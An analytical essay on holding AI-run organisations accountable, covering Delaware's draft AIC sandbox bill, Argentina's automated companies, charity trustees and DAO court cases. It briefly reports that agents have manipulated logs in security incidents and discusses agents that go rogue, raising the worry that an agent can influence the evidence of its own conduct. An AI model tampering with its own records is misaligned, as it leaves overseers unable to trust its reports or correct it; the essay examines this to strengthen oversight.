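There is decent indirect evidence that they could move, though it concerns companies in general. LoPucki explains that a company can form in one place and operate almost anywhere else, while the law of the place where it formed continues to govern its internal affairs. Governments compete for the fees, which provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. The AI-designed gift card shop described earlier is registered in the British Virgin Islands, which fits Nay's claim, but companies register there for many reasons unrelated to AI.

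However, the evidence suggests that legal personality can help owners stay anonymous. LoPucki found that most American states sold companies without asking who owned them. He cites a 2015 newspaper investigation that found shell companies had bought three-quarters of the homes sold for more than $5 million in Los Angeles over three years. The companies' legal form helped to hide the buyers. Congress later required many companies to report their owners, but Arbel and colleagues note that by March 2025 the Treasury had exempted companies formed in the United States.

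Legal recognition makes an AI-run organisation less anonymous only if the state requires owners to give their names, and an owner who wants secrecy can register elsewhere. Honest owners have less need to leave. Andon Labs, for example, opened a shop under an AI manager without any special legal form, by signing the lease and employing the staff itself. To show that refusing recognition drives founders elsewhere, Nay would need something like a comparison of where they register AI-run companies before and after a government accepts or rejects them. Delaware might eventually make such a comparison possible if its bill passes.

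Arbel and colleagues think that governments can limit the problem even if some companies leave. An offshore company still needs customers and computing power, and a large country could deny it access to both unless the company registered. That might work well against a company that sells to Americans or rents space in American data centres, but it would do much less about a program that runs on its own machines abroad and takes payment only in cryptocurrency.

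## The Delaware and Argentine bills for AI-run companies

Nay's warning about offshore companies is now part of the case for a bill in Delaware. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form would make an agent's conduct visible and traceable, and would give injured people something to claim against. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, whose office registers companies. The bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent and owned by a single member. The draft would require an AIC to keep many records, but the public would see very few of them.

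### How far the Delaware draft has got

In June 2025 the Delaware General Assembly passed *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the secretary of state on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government relaxes some of its rules for a limited time. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee responsible, told WHYY that this differs from the sealed computing environments that engineers also call sandboxes.

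The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed her own group to investigate a possible structure, which the subcommittee would then refine into a bill. According to Spotlight Delaware, the main drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger.

The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and has no bill number or sponsor. At the end of October the full AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it,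 and linked to the June text as the current proposal. If legislators take it up in January, it will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it creates a $1,000 annual tax on each AIC.

### Who would admit a company

To register an AIC, an existing Delaware company or other entity would first have to apply to a Sandbox Committee with ten voting members. The secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the AI Commission would sit because of their jobs. The governor would choose two lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the secretary of state would choose two more members. Four legislators would attend without votes. Any decision would need six votes. The governor and the secretary could remove their six appointees at will, and the secretary would also have a vote, so together they could usually get a majority.

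Applicants would have to describe how the test would benefit the public, what risks it posed to counterparties and others, and how they would wind it down. They would also have to disclose past convictions and civil judgments, prove they had enough capital, and swear they could shut the agent off.

Companies could ask for exemptions from any state law, regulation or licensing requirement, except criminal and consumer-protection law. The agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. When Spotlight Delaware asked which exemptions companies would want, Callahan and another member of the subcommittee, Allan Kyle, couldn't say.

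Banking is the only business the draft prohibits. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said he didn't think a company would do that in the real world. The public would therefore depend more on the committee's judgement than on a list of forbidden activities. The programme's administrator, who is the secretary of state or someone she designates, would have ten business days to check an application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation. The committee would normally decide within thirty days of the filing, but it could extend the deadline.

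The programme would last 30 months and each test at most 24. The whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. If the programme started six months after enactment, the latest date the draft allows, the programme and the Act would end together. The committee would then have six months to publish its final report, but the Act requiring it would have expired. Companies would also have to keep their records for two years after leaving the programme, and for any company that ran a full 24-month test, that period would run past the Act's expiry. The draft does not settle whether either duty would survive.

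### What an AIC would have to tell counterparties

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC would have to give seven pieces of information, which section 8008 lists:

- the name and contact details of its owner;
- the owner's registration number in the programme;
- that the state has authorised the test, and that the owner and the AIC have some protection from liability;
- that the state does not endorse the test;
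- that the test is temporary, and when it will end;
- how to complain to the administrator or the attorney general;
- that by going ahead, the counterparty accepts Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, as the only place to bring a case.

An ordinary supplier rarely learns this much about a new customer, but none of the seven disclosures plainly states that an AI agent makes the decisions. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that counterparties would know they were dealing with an autonomous entity. A careful one could work it out, because the company's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, and its certificate of formation would have to state that an AI agent manages it. But a builder who got an email from "Kitchen Fund AIC" might not know what the letters stood for. The committee could fix this easily, since it can require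 further disclosures.

The owner's name might not identify a person either. During the test programme the owner must itself be an entity, so the builder might learn only the name of a limited liability company. The owner would have to name a human point of contact to the state and a human representative to the registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for the AIC, but neither name would go on the public certificate. The certificate would name whoever signed it, but the owner could have an agent sign.

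### What records an AIC would have to keep

The Delaware General Assembly's draft requires the AI manager to keep a signed record of "any action" it takes. Software signs a record by attaching an electronic mark that authenticates it. Suppose the agent running the school-kitchen charity asks three builders for quotes, hires one and pays a deposit. It would have to record each request, the contract and the payment, but not why it rejected the other two builders.

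The record-keeping rule goes further. It covers whatever the owner or the AIC receives or produces in the ordinary course of business in connection with the test. A record includes all the information that the agent takes in or puts out. A public ledger would show only the deposit, but under this rule the rejected builders' quotes would also have to stay on file. An investigator could compare them with the winning quote and see, for example, that the agent had hired the most expensive builder.

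The agent would write the record of its own actions, which is a weakness. Fasken notes that agents have manipulated logs in recent security incidents, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence. State representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. Fasken also describes limits built into the AI before it starts work, which it would have to check before each action. Neither safeguard is in the June text. They may come from later discussions or from plans for how companies would take part, but the published wording would let an owner leave them out.

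The company's operating agreement would have to summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The draft doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, so it might read "a large language model, trained mainly on public text, that can negotiate contracts and make payments". The owner could then switch to a model that behaved quite differently without changing the agreement, as long as the summary was still correct. Anyone who later investigated a bad decision would need to know which model had made it. The summary wouldn't show that, though the retained records might.

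The administrator could ask for any of these records, and the owner would have to produce them promptly. Owners would also have to report adverse events and send periodic reports, in a form that the committee would decide later. This would give a regulator far more information than Andon Market's customers or Running Unattended's visitors have. However, the administrator would not be required to review it at any particular time.

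### Who could see the records

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the programme is meant to test this kind of commerce "in daylight". Under section 8011, however, anything that an applicant or owner gives the administrator or the committee would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, so journalists, donors and neighbours would have no right to it. Officials could share it with other state agencies, federal agencies, foreign regulators, auditors and grand juries, and it could be disclosed in a case brought by law enforcement.

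The secrecy rule also covers applications. A company would have to tell the state what risks its test posed to the public, but the public would have no right to read that information. People might be able to find out which laws the company no longer had to follow, because the committee's approval order would have to list the exemptions, and the secrecy rule may not apply to the order, which is the state's own document. However, the draft does not require the committee to publish the order.

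If officials passed a complaint about an AIC, or the results of an investigation, to another agency, the AIC's owner could not disclose that information to the public unless some law required it. An owner who wanted to publish every complaint, as a conscientious charity might, could be forbidden to do so.

The operating agreement would stay private because nobody has to file it. A counterparty or donor would see it only if the company chose to share it. The certificate of formation would be public, but the draft limits it to the names of the company, its owner and its registered agent, the relevant addresses, a statement that an AI agent manages the company, and a description of the company's purpose. An owner couldn't put the agent's summary or a link to its code on the public register, though the company could still publish its code or its payments elsewhere.

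The draft would let the member see any company record, and a former member could get records from its period of ownership by giving ten days' notice. Creditors, employees and donors get no such right. The unpaid builder could presumably obtain documents by suing, but that is slow and expensive.

There is a reasonable case for some confidentiality, since companies have trade secrets and an owner may report a failure more fully if the report won't soon be public. But the draft doesn't separate trade secrets from other records, and it sets no date after which the records become public. Outsiders would get a final report on the whole programme, plus any interim reports the committee chose to publish. These could include test results, but the committee would decide how much to reveal about any one company. In Bovens's terms, the state would be a forum with real powers, while the public would have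 to rely on the state.

### Non-profits and individual donors

The Delaware General Assembly's draft lets an AIC have any lawful purpose "regardless of whether for profit", so the school-kitchen charity could in principle become one. But the draft has no separate rules for non-profits. An AIC can pay money to its owner as long as enough capital remains, and when it closes, the owner gets whatever is left after debts. That is normal for a business, but donors expect a charity's money to stay with the cause. To keep it there, they would have to rely on the operating agreement, which they might never see, or on charity and tax law outside the draft.

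It is also doubtful that individuals could give to such a charity. Section 8007 allows a company to test its innovation only "with a counterparty". The draft defines a counterparty as an entity that enters into transactions with the AIC, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Griffith likewise told Delaware Public Media that companies in the programme wouldn't do business with the general public. The draft never mentions donors, so this conclusion is an interpretation of its definitions, not a settled rule.

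On the stricter reading, accepting $50 from a person would be part of the test, so the AIC couldn't do it. It could take money only from entities such as foundations, companies and other charities. A person who wanted to support the kitchens would have to give to one of those, which could then make a grant to the AIC. The intermediary would receive the seven warnings and know where to complain, but the original donor might never learn that an AI was spending the money.

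Under the looser reading, a gift pays for a test but isn't itself one. If the innovation is an agent that hires builders, the test takes place when the agent deals with builders. Individuals could then donate, but they still wouldn't be counterparties, so the AIC would owe them none of the warnings. Under either reading, the draft gives individual donors no right to be told anything.

The same definition affects other people who deal with the charity. A builder who trades under her own name, without forming a company, is an individual, so the agent might have to hire a larger firm instead. If employment counts as part of the test, the agent also couldn't employ a cook directly and would need a staffing company. These limits would protect people from a risky experiment, but after 30 months Delaware would have learned little about how an AI-run organisation treats the people with the least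 power to question it.

### Suspension, dissolution and the courts

An AI agent can do a lot of damage in a day, so a regulator needs to be able to act quickly. The administrator could suspend a test immediately, or end it and order the AIC dissolved. She would need reasonable grounds to believe the owner had broken the law or the programme's rules, gone beyond the approved purpose, or otherwise harmed the state or its residents. She could also act if she believed the owner was about to do so.

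The owner could appeal to the Sandbox Committee, which the secretary of state chairs. Unless she had passed the administrator's job to someone else, she would preside over an appeal against her own decision. The draft doesn't require her to step aside, although the state's general ethics rules might. If the committee suspended the test or revoked the owner's place, the owner couldn't challenge that decision under the Administrative Procedures Act, the law people normally use to challenge state agencies. Under the draft, the decision is also not "otherwise appealable".

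The draft's limits on review also apply to outsiders. Nobody could appeal against a company's admission, however risky the company looked. The exclusion from the Administrative Procedures Act covers every decision about running or enforcing the programme, probably including a decision not to act against a harmful company. It also covers the committee's rules, so the committee could write them without the usual public procedures. The draft leaves open whether a court would still hear a constitutional challenge.

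The part of the draft that creates AICs would give courts a larger role in closing a company. A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that had too little capital, acted unlawfully or outside its purpose, or went 30 days without an AI agent. The court could choose a milder remedy instead. The unpaid builder could apply as a creditor, but a donor to the charity normally isn't a creditor and would have to persuade one of the two officials to act.

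Fasken asks what would happen to an AIC's contracts if officials shut it down. The draft partly addresses this by requiring applicants to explain in advance how they would fulfil or transfer their obligations, and by requiring a dissolved AIC to settle its debts before its owner receives anything. These rules would help a builder with half a kitchen left to finish, provided the company still had the money.

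### The secretary of state and Norm Ai

Patibanda-Sanchez would administer the programme, chair the committee that oversees it and choose two of the committee's members. She also made the public case for the programme jointly with Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses to take part. Their article disclosed both facts, but her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements existed. Delaware Public Media later reported that the state had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September.

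The chair of a congressional committee has warned of "regulatory capture", in which private interests use rules to lock out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. There are some good replies to this warning. The payment was small, and Nay has no seat on the subcommittee that produced the draft. Griffith says the subcommittee's work was separate from the secretary's. Richards, Layton & Finger points out that practising lawyers have always helped write Delaware's company statutes.

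These replies address who wrote the draft but not who would supervise the companies. The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, describes a Norm Ai product in which a second AI checks each of an agent's actions against limits set by legal specialists. The newsletter claims that the resulting record would meet the draft's logging requirement. The newsletter is weak evidence, and the state has not said that it would require or prefer the product. But if companies adopted it, the administrator would be judging logs produced by software from a firm that helped design the programme.

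Delaware also stands to make money. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. Taxes and fees from companies already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. The experiment itself would add little, because a hundred AICs would pay only $100,000 a year in tax. The large sums would come from making the new form permanent and popular, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that she wants to move it into ordinary law if the tests go well. As the official in charge of judging the experiment, she would therefore have a reason to hope it succeeded. She could still judge it fairly, as many officials in that position do, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the records would be secret and the courts mostly excluded.

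### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has a more openly commercial aim. iProfesional's *Sociedades de inteligencia artificial* reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, wants AI agents from around the world to incorporate in Argentina so the country can tax what they produce. He takes Ireland as his model. The proposal is part of a bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972.

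The Argentine bill's main definition is in article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*. A company of any type in the new law becomes an "automated company" if it pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Delaware's definition depends instead on who manages the company. Andon Market has an AI manager but also has human staff, so it wouldn't be an automated company under Argentina's definition. A business whose owner made all the big decisions and left the daily work to software might be one.

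Daniel Vítolo, who used to run the government's companies inspectorate, says in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that AI is not yet a legal subject in Argentina and that the media have exaggerated the Argentine bill. News coverage has described the bill as giving AI legal personality, but the wording of article 14 supports Vítolo. An automated company would be a company of an existing type, and the company, not the software, would own the assets and pay for any damage its AI agents caused.

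The owners would not normally have to pay. If the harm was intentional, however, a claimant could reach their personal wealth and a prosecutor could charge them, according to Pessarini in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer she interviewed, thinks this would rarely work, because algorithms have no will and their acts would be hard to attribute even to a person registered as responsible. The Delaware bill would address part of this problem by having courts presume that an agent knew and intended certain things.

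The Argentine bill draws on a paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the head of the satellite company Satellogic. His plan included supervisory bodies, insurance, an off switch and a committee of humans who would share liability with the company. Maximiliano Firtman, a technology expert, told Pessarini that the bill specifies none of these. Article 14's definition doesn't require a human representative either, although the rules for the type of company the owners choose might. If Firtman is right, Argentina would offer the legal form with much less supervision than Delaware proposes. Founders who disliked Delaware's committee could then register in Argentina instead, and LoPucki worried about this kind of competition between governments.

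The bill would also give DAOs a legal form of their own. It defines them as organisations that operate wholly or partly autonomously under rules in their founding document or their software protocol. A company that used a blockchain only for record-keeping wouldn't qualify. Members could hold their shares as tokens on a distributed ledger "or other technology", so the clause doesn't by itself require a DAO to keep a ledger that outsiders can read. Serdán warns that nobody could fully audit what happens inside a working DAO. This is a fair warning about a DAO that leaves its decisions to an AI, but it is too pessimistic about payments and votes on a public ledger.

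The government told MDZ that it would have the votes to pass the bill. Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that Sturzenegger defended the bill in late June before the Senate's committee on general legislation, where the objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Pessarini reported that the bill was still in committee three months later.

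## The case for keeping named people answerable

Kargieman's plan for Argentina's automated companies included a committee of humans who would share liability with the company, but the bill apparently left it out. People who hold the third position think this is the safeguard a government should be least willing to drop. They accept that open code and registration can help, but say an organisation is accountable only if identifiable people owe duties for what it does and can face personal consequences for neglecting them. Charity law in England and Wales already works this way.

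### Why trustees can't promise to follow code

Trustees control a charity and owe it duties of loyalty and care. If the school-kitchen charity were English, a trustee whose sister owned a building firm couldn't secretly steer the contract to her, and no trustee could take a commission from the winning builder. A trustee who approved a $50,000 payment without looking at the quote might have breached the duty of care. A court can order trustees to repay money lost through a breach, and the Charity Commission, the regulator, can remove them.

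Matthew Shillito of Lancaster University argues in *Decentralised governance and the fiduciary architecture of charity law* (2026) that this system is structurally incompatible with DAOs. He calls the main obstacle a "fiduciary bottleneck". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to put another's interests first. English law doesn't treat a DAO as a legal person, so it can't own property, sign a building contract or claim a charity's tax reliefs. Even if thousands of the kitchen charity's donors held tokens and voted to hire a builder, the charity would have no contract until somebody with legal capacity made one.

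DAOs often get round this by setting up an ordinary legal entity, known as a wrapper, to act for them. An English charity might use a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders but does have directors, who are also the charity's trustees. According to Shillito's summary of the article *Charity Law and the Limits of DAO Integration*, the trustees can't agree in advance to follow the token holders' decisions, because the law requires them to use their own judgement. If they promised this in January and learned in June that the chosen builder had used unsafe wiring elsewhere, keeping the promise could conflict with their duty as trustees.

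Trustees must also override a vote that would breach their duty of care or take the charity outside its purposes. If the token holders voted unanimously to spend the kitchen money on a cryptocurrency conference, the trustees would have to refuse.

It is hard for trustees to do their job if a smart contract pays out as soon as voting closes. A charity with a treasury contract would need a delay before each payment and a way for the trustees to block it, so that they could protect the charity from a foolish vote. They needn't have the power to send the money elsewhere or raise the spending limits, so the contract could still protect donors from a dishonest trustee.

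Shillito says the conflict won't go away as regulators get used to the technology. This is persuasive as an account of present law. He notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, declined to recommend a special legal form for DAOs. The case law supports him less strongly. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), a company that said it had lost access to its bitcoin after a hack wanted software developers to help it recover the coins. The Court of Appeal decided only that there was an arguable case that the developers owed duties to users, and the claim never reached trial.

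Shillito also thinks the conflict explains why hardly any charities have adopted DAOs, but they may have simpler reasons, such as the unstable price of cryptocurrency. A legislature could also change the law. His article shows what a government would have to give up if it let a charity operate without trustees, but it can't show that governments should never allow this.

### From votes to an AI's decisions

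Shillito writes about token holders and automatic execution, so applying his argument to an AI manager is an inference, though a fairly safe one for most purposes. Like a DAO, an AI agent has no legal personality in England, so a trustee or a company would have to make any contract it recommended. Trustees couldn't promise to follow every recommendation, and would have to reject any that breached their duties. These rules apply whether the advice comes from a vote, a consultant or a program.

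The inference is less certain when the agent acts without asking first. The Trustee Act 2000 lets the trustees of a charitable trust delegate some jobs, including carrying out a decision they have already made. They could probably use software for these jobs. If the trustees had chosen a builder, an agent could send the order and pay the invoices. Letting the agent choose the builder would be harder to defend, because it would be deciding how to spend the charity's money. A charity with a different legal form might have more freedom under its own rules, but its trustees would still have to supervise the agent.

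An agent could also make supervision much harder. Token holders might vote once a week on a written proposal that a trustee has time to read, whereas an agent could compare hundreds of suppliers overnight and give the trustees one name. Shillito explains who must answer for the choice, but not how that person could understand it.

Still, having a trustee satisfies Bovens's test, which is hard to do under the first two positions. The regulator can ask the trustee why the charity chose a builder who charged 40 per cent more than the others, and can act if the answer is poor. If the trustee answers, "The software recommended it," the regulator could reasonably ask what the trustee did to check the recommendation.

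### How American courts reached the people behind a DAO

Two American cases tested whether an organisation could avoid the law by saying that nobody was in charge. Both concerned bZx DAO, which renamed itself Ooki DAO in late 2021.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a company whose software let people borrow against their cryptocurrency and bet on price movements. In August 2021 the company handed control of the software to a DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, the founders told their community that this would protect the business from regulators. The CFTC thought the business was offering illegal trading and failing to check its customers' identities. In September 2022 it settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO.

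In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the agency argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. It counted token holders as members if they had voted on how to run the business. The DAO had no office where the agency could deliver the lawsuit, so the agency sent the papers through the website's help box and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Several cryptocurrency groups objected to this. Judge William Orrick had the agency serve the two founders as well, and then allowed the case to continue.

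Nobody defended the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, and banned it from trading. The case shows that a court will treat a DAO as something a regulator can sue. It is weaker evidence that regulators can find everyone behind one, since the two people who paid had been publicly known as the founders from the start.

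*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* arose from a theft in November 2021, when a hacker sent a malicious email to one of the project's developers, obtained the private keys and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. A group of users who said they had lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership. American law can recognise a general partnership whenever people run a business together for profit, even if they never meant to form one. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts.

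In March 2023 a federal judge in California let the claim go ahead against the founders and two investment firms that allegedly held tokens. He gave weight to the token holders' ability to vote on the DAO's affairs and share in its profits. He dismissed two other companies because the users hadn't alleged that they held tokens. The judge was deciding only whether the claim was plausible, so the ruling didn't establish that anyone had been negligent or that the DAO was a partnership.

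The partnership theory could be very harsh on passive token holders, because each partner may have to pay the whole debt and then try to recover the others' shares. Someone with $50 of tokens who had never voted could in principle face a claim for $1.7 million because a developer opened a malicious email. In practice the users pursued the founders and investment firms, who were easier to find and had more money, but small holders had no guarantee of avoiding a claim.

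The CFTC's theory discourages voting because it spares people who never vote. Commissioner Summer Mersinger made this objection in her dissent from the decision to bring the case. A careful holder who voted for better identity checks would become a member of the association, while a much larger holder who ignored every vote wouldn't. This is a bad incentive if accountability depends on members taking an interest.

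A later case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), suggests a sensible limit on liability. Another judge in California let a claim proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run a DAO, but dismissed the claim against a fourth because the claimant hadn't shown that it did much more than invest. The ruling ties liability more closely to real influence, though courts haven't settled the point.

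Neither theory fits an AI-run charity well. A partnership requires a business run for profit, and the school-kitchen charity isn't one. Its donors might form an unincorporated association, but California protects members of non-profit associations from liability based only on their membership. And if an agent made all the decisions, there might be no votes to show who was involved. A court would probably look for whoever set up the agent, paid for its computing power or could switch it off. The DAO cases suggest courts would be willing to look, but they offer little help if that person has stayed anonymous.

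### Whether a company can blame its agent

Even when a claimant finds the right company, the company may say that the AI acted on its own. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, is critical of this argument. CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports remarks from September 2026 in which he objected to descriptions of agents that "break loose" with desires of their own. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that reviews of recent incidents had shown that the systems were following their instructions, and suggested that existing law on disclosing data breaches could apply to AI developers.

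Ferguson's conference remarks don't bind the FTC or the courts. They also leave some doubt about whom he would blame, because "developer" could mean the company that trained the model or the one that gave the agent its job. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, merely because customers might use a general-purpose tool deceptively. The two positions are consistent if he thinks whoever gives the instruction is responsible.

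Holding a named person answerable works best when somebody has ordered the harmful act. Andon Labs told its AI agent Luna to open a shop and turn a profit, but nobody told it to ignore an employee's lateness for months. In most decisions in an AI-run organisation, a person will choose the goal and the agent will choose the steps. Ferguson's comparison of AI to a tool would still make the owner responsible, but the owner could reasonably reply that tools rarely make hiring decisions.

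The law is also less settled than he implied. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, while experts warn that American law may not cover agents that go rogue. Zweifel-Keegan thinks consumer-protection law covers what a company's agents do, but that criminal hacking law may not. Hacking offences usually require intent, which is hard to prove against an owner who never expected the agent to break into anything.

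California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with one part of the problem. When a claimant alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". Suppose the kitchen charity's agent buys a faulty stove in California and a cook is burned. If the cook sues, neither the charity nor the software company can defend itself by arguing that no human chose the stove.

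The charity and the software company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, that the agent's choice didn't cause it, or that someone else was more to blame. AB 316 prevents them from blaming the AI itself, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the cook would still have to prove a case. The charity and the software company could also blame each other, and both could blame the stove's manufacturer, so the problem of many hands remains.

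In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI agents. It says that people remain responsible for what agents do, and that organisations should decide in advance what each group is responsible for, including the leaders who set the goals, the teams that build and secure the system, the outside suppliers and the staff who use it. It also recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access and identify the points at which a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse.

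For the kitchen charity, this might mean that the agent could request quotes freely but would need a named person's approval to sign a building contract. The framework warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right, and recommends checking whether human oversight actually works. This is more useful than telling a company to keep a human involved. But a company can ignore the advice without breaking the law, and outsiders may never learn whom it made responsible.

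### Comer's letter to Delaware

The dispute over named people has reached Congress through the Delaware bill. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026, concerned that the new type of company could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from "responsibility for reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY, he asked for documents and communications going back to January 2025, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs". He also complained that officials who praised the scheme for making an agent's decisions transparent had not been open about how they developed it. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer also wanted details of safety assessments and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting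 what states do.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Delaware might be trying to give businesses legal certainty. But he thought the most likely outcome was an "overly generous liability shield" for which nobody had developed a good justification. His remarks appear in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

An owner could lose limited liability by leaving the company short of capital or using it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. TechSpot notes another exception for an owner who allowed activities that they knew, or should have known, were outside the company's purpose. None of these exceptions clearly covers ordinary carelessness by the agent. If the agent hired an incompetent electrician for a school kitchen and the building caught fire, it would have been acting within the company's purpose, and the owner might owe nothing beyond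 the money already in the company.

Owners of ordinary companies have similar protection, but those companies usually have a human manager as well. This is the main reason the protection is too generous when the manager is an AI. Human managers who injure someone through their own negligence can be personally liable, even if they were working for the company. An AI manager can't be, because it has no money and isn't a legal person, so the victim has one fewer person to sue. Requiring more capital or insurance could replace the manager's money, but it wouldn't provide anyone to explain the decision.

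Delaware has so far responded informally. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Meyer then pointed out that a congressman from Kentucky had written to him just before an election, and said the state would wait "till the political winds die down", according to Delaware Public Media. Representative Griffith defended the draft by citing the agent's logs and the ban on dealing with the general public. But another Democratic legislator, Frank Burns, said the liability protection would encourage companies to use riskier models, and that concerns about AI weren't partisan.

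Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, had already given the best answer to the substance of Comer's argument in July. In a Bloomberg Law article that WHYY quotes, she said that Delaware was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone. That aim is reasonable, since an injured person may benefit from knowing exactly whom to sue. But a law can make clear who is liable and still leave that party with too little money to pay the damages.

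Comer asked for a response by 9 November, and Delaware doesn't appear to have published one. He may not be able to press the matter for much longer, because Democrats will control the House and its subpoena power from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Robert Garcia, the committee's incoming chair according to Sprunt (2026) in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*, could continue the inquiry or let it lapse.

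### Whether the named person is only a figurehead

Suppose the kitchen charity grows and its agent makes 2,000 decisions a day. Spending a minute on each would take a trustee more than 33 hours. In practice, the trustee would approve almost everything or look at a summary the agent had written. The public would have someone to blame when a decision went badly, but that person might have had no realistic chance to prevent it.

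Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the supervision expected of them. He also warned that promising supervision can make a bad system look acceptable.

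The objection is a strong one against a rule that makes someone answer for every decision as if they had made it. Andon Market had human supervisors and relatively few staff, yet one employee kept arriving late for months before anyone stepped in. Supervisors of a much larger organisation would miss more.

The objection that nobody can review every decision is weaker against a rule that makes people answer for how they set up and monitored the system. A trustee may be unable to read 2,000 decisions, but can bar the agent from signing contracts above $2,000, have someone check a sample of its decisions, and make sure that staff can stop it. British banking regulation already treats senior managers in roughly this way. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer,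 Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the move. An outside supplier had done much of the work, but Abarca was still responsible for getting proper assurance that the supplier was ready.

A charity trustee is often an unpaid volunteer with far less technical help than a bank executive. If trustees are held to too high a standard, competent people will refuse the job, and the charity may be left with trustees who don't understand the risk. English courts can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably, but it would help more if a regulator explained what reasonable supervision of an AI agent involves. Without that guidance, a cautious trustee might ban the agent altogether, and a careless one might assume the software company had taken care of everything.

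A worse kind of figurehead is someone the real owner pays to sign documents and ask no questions. Registering this person satisfies the form of the third position but defeats its purpose. The law can respond by also holding responsible the people who really control the organisation, whatever their titles. It also needs to ensure there is money for victims. Werbach's preconditions for law to work on AI agents, in *Agents, Inc*, include identifying responsible actors, tracing causes, establishing who had authority and, for risky activities, having funds available. A nominee with no money meets only the first of these, and meets it poorly.

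### Bringing back central control

Supporters of DAOs have a different complaint. They wanted an organisation in which no treasurer could steal the money and no small group could overrule the members, and a wrapper with trustees brings such a group back. Shillito acknowledges this and calls it a paradox of re-centralisation, because giving a DAO legal standing also returns responsibility to identifiable directors or trustees.

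Keeping named trustees in charge is a real loss for donors who have good reason to distrust them. Trustees who could block an unsafe building contract could also block a good one because they disliked the builder. They might also pressure the AI agent by rejecting its recommendations until it suggested a friend's firm. A corrupt official would find it harder to threaten an anonymous group of token holders than three trustees whose home addresses can be found.

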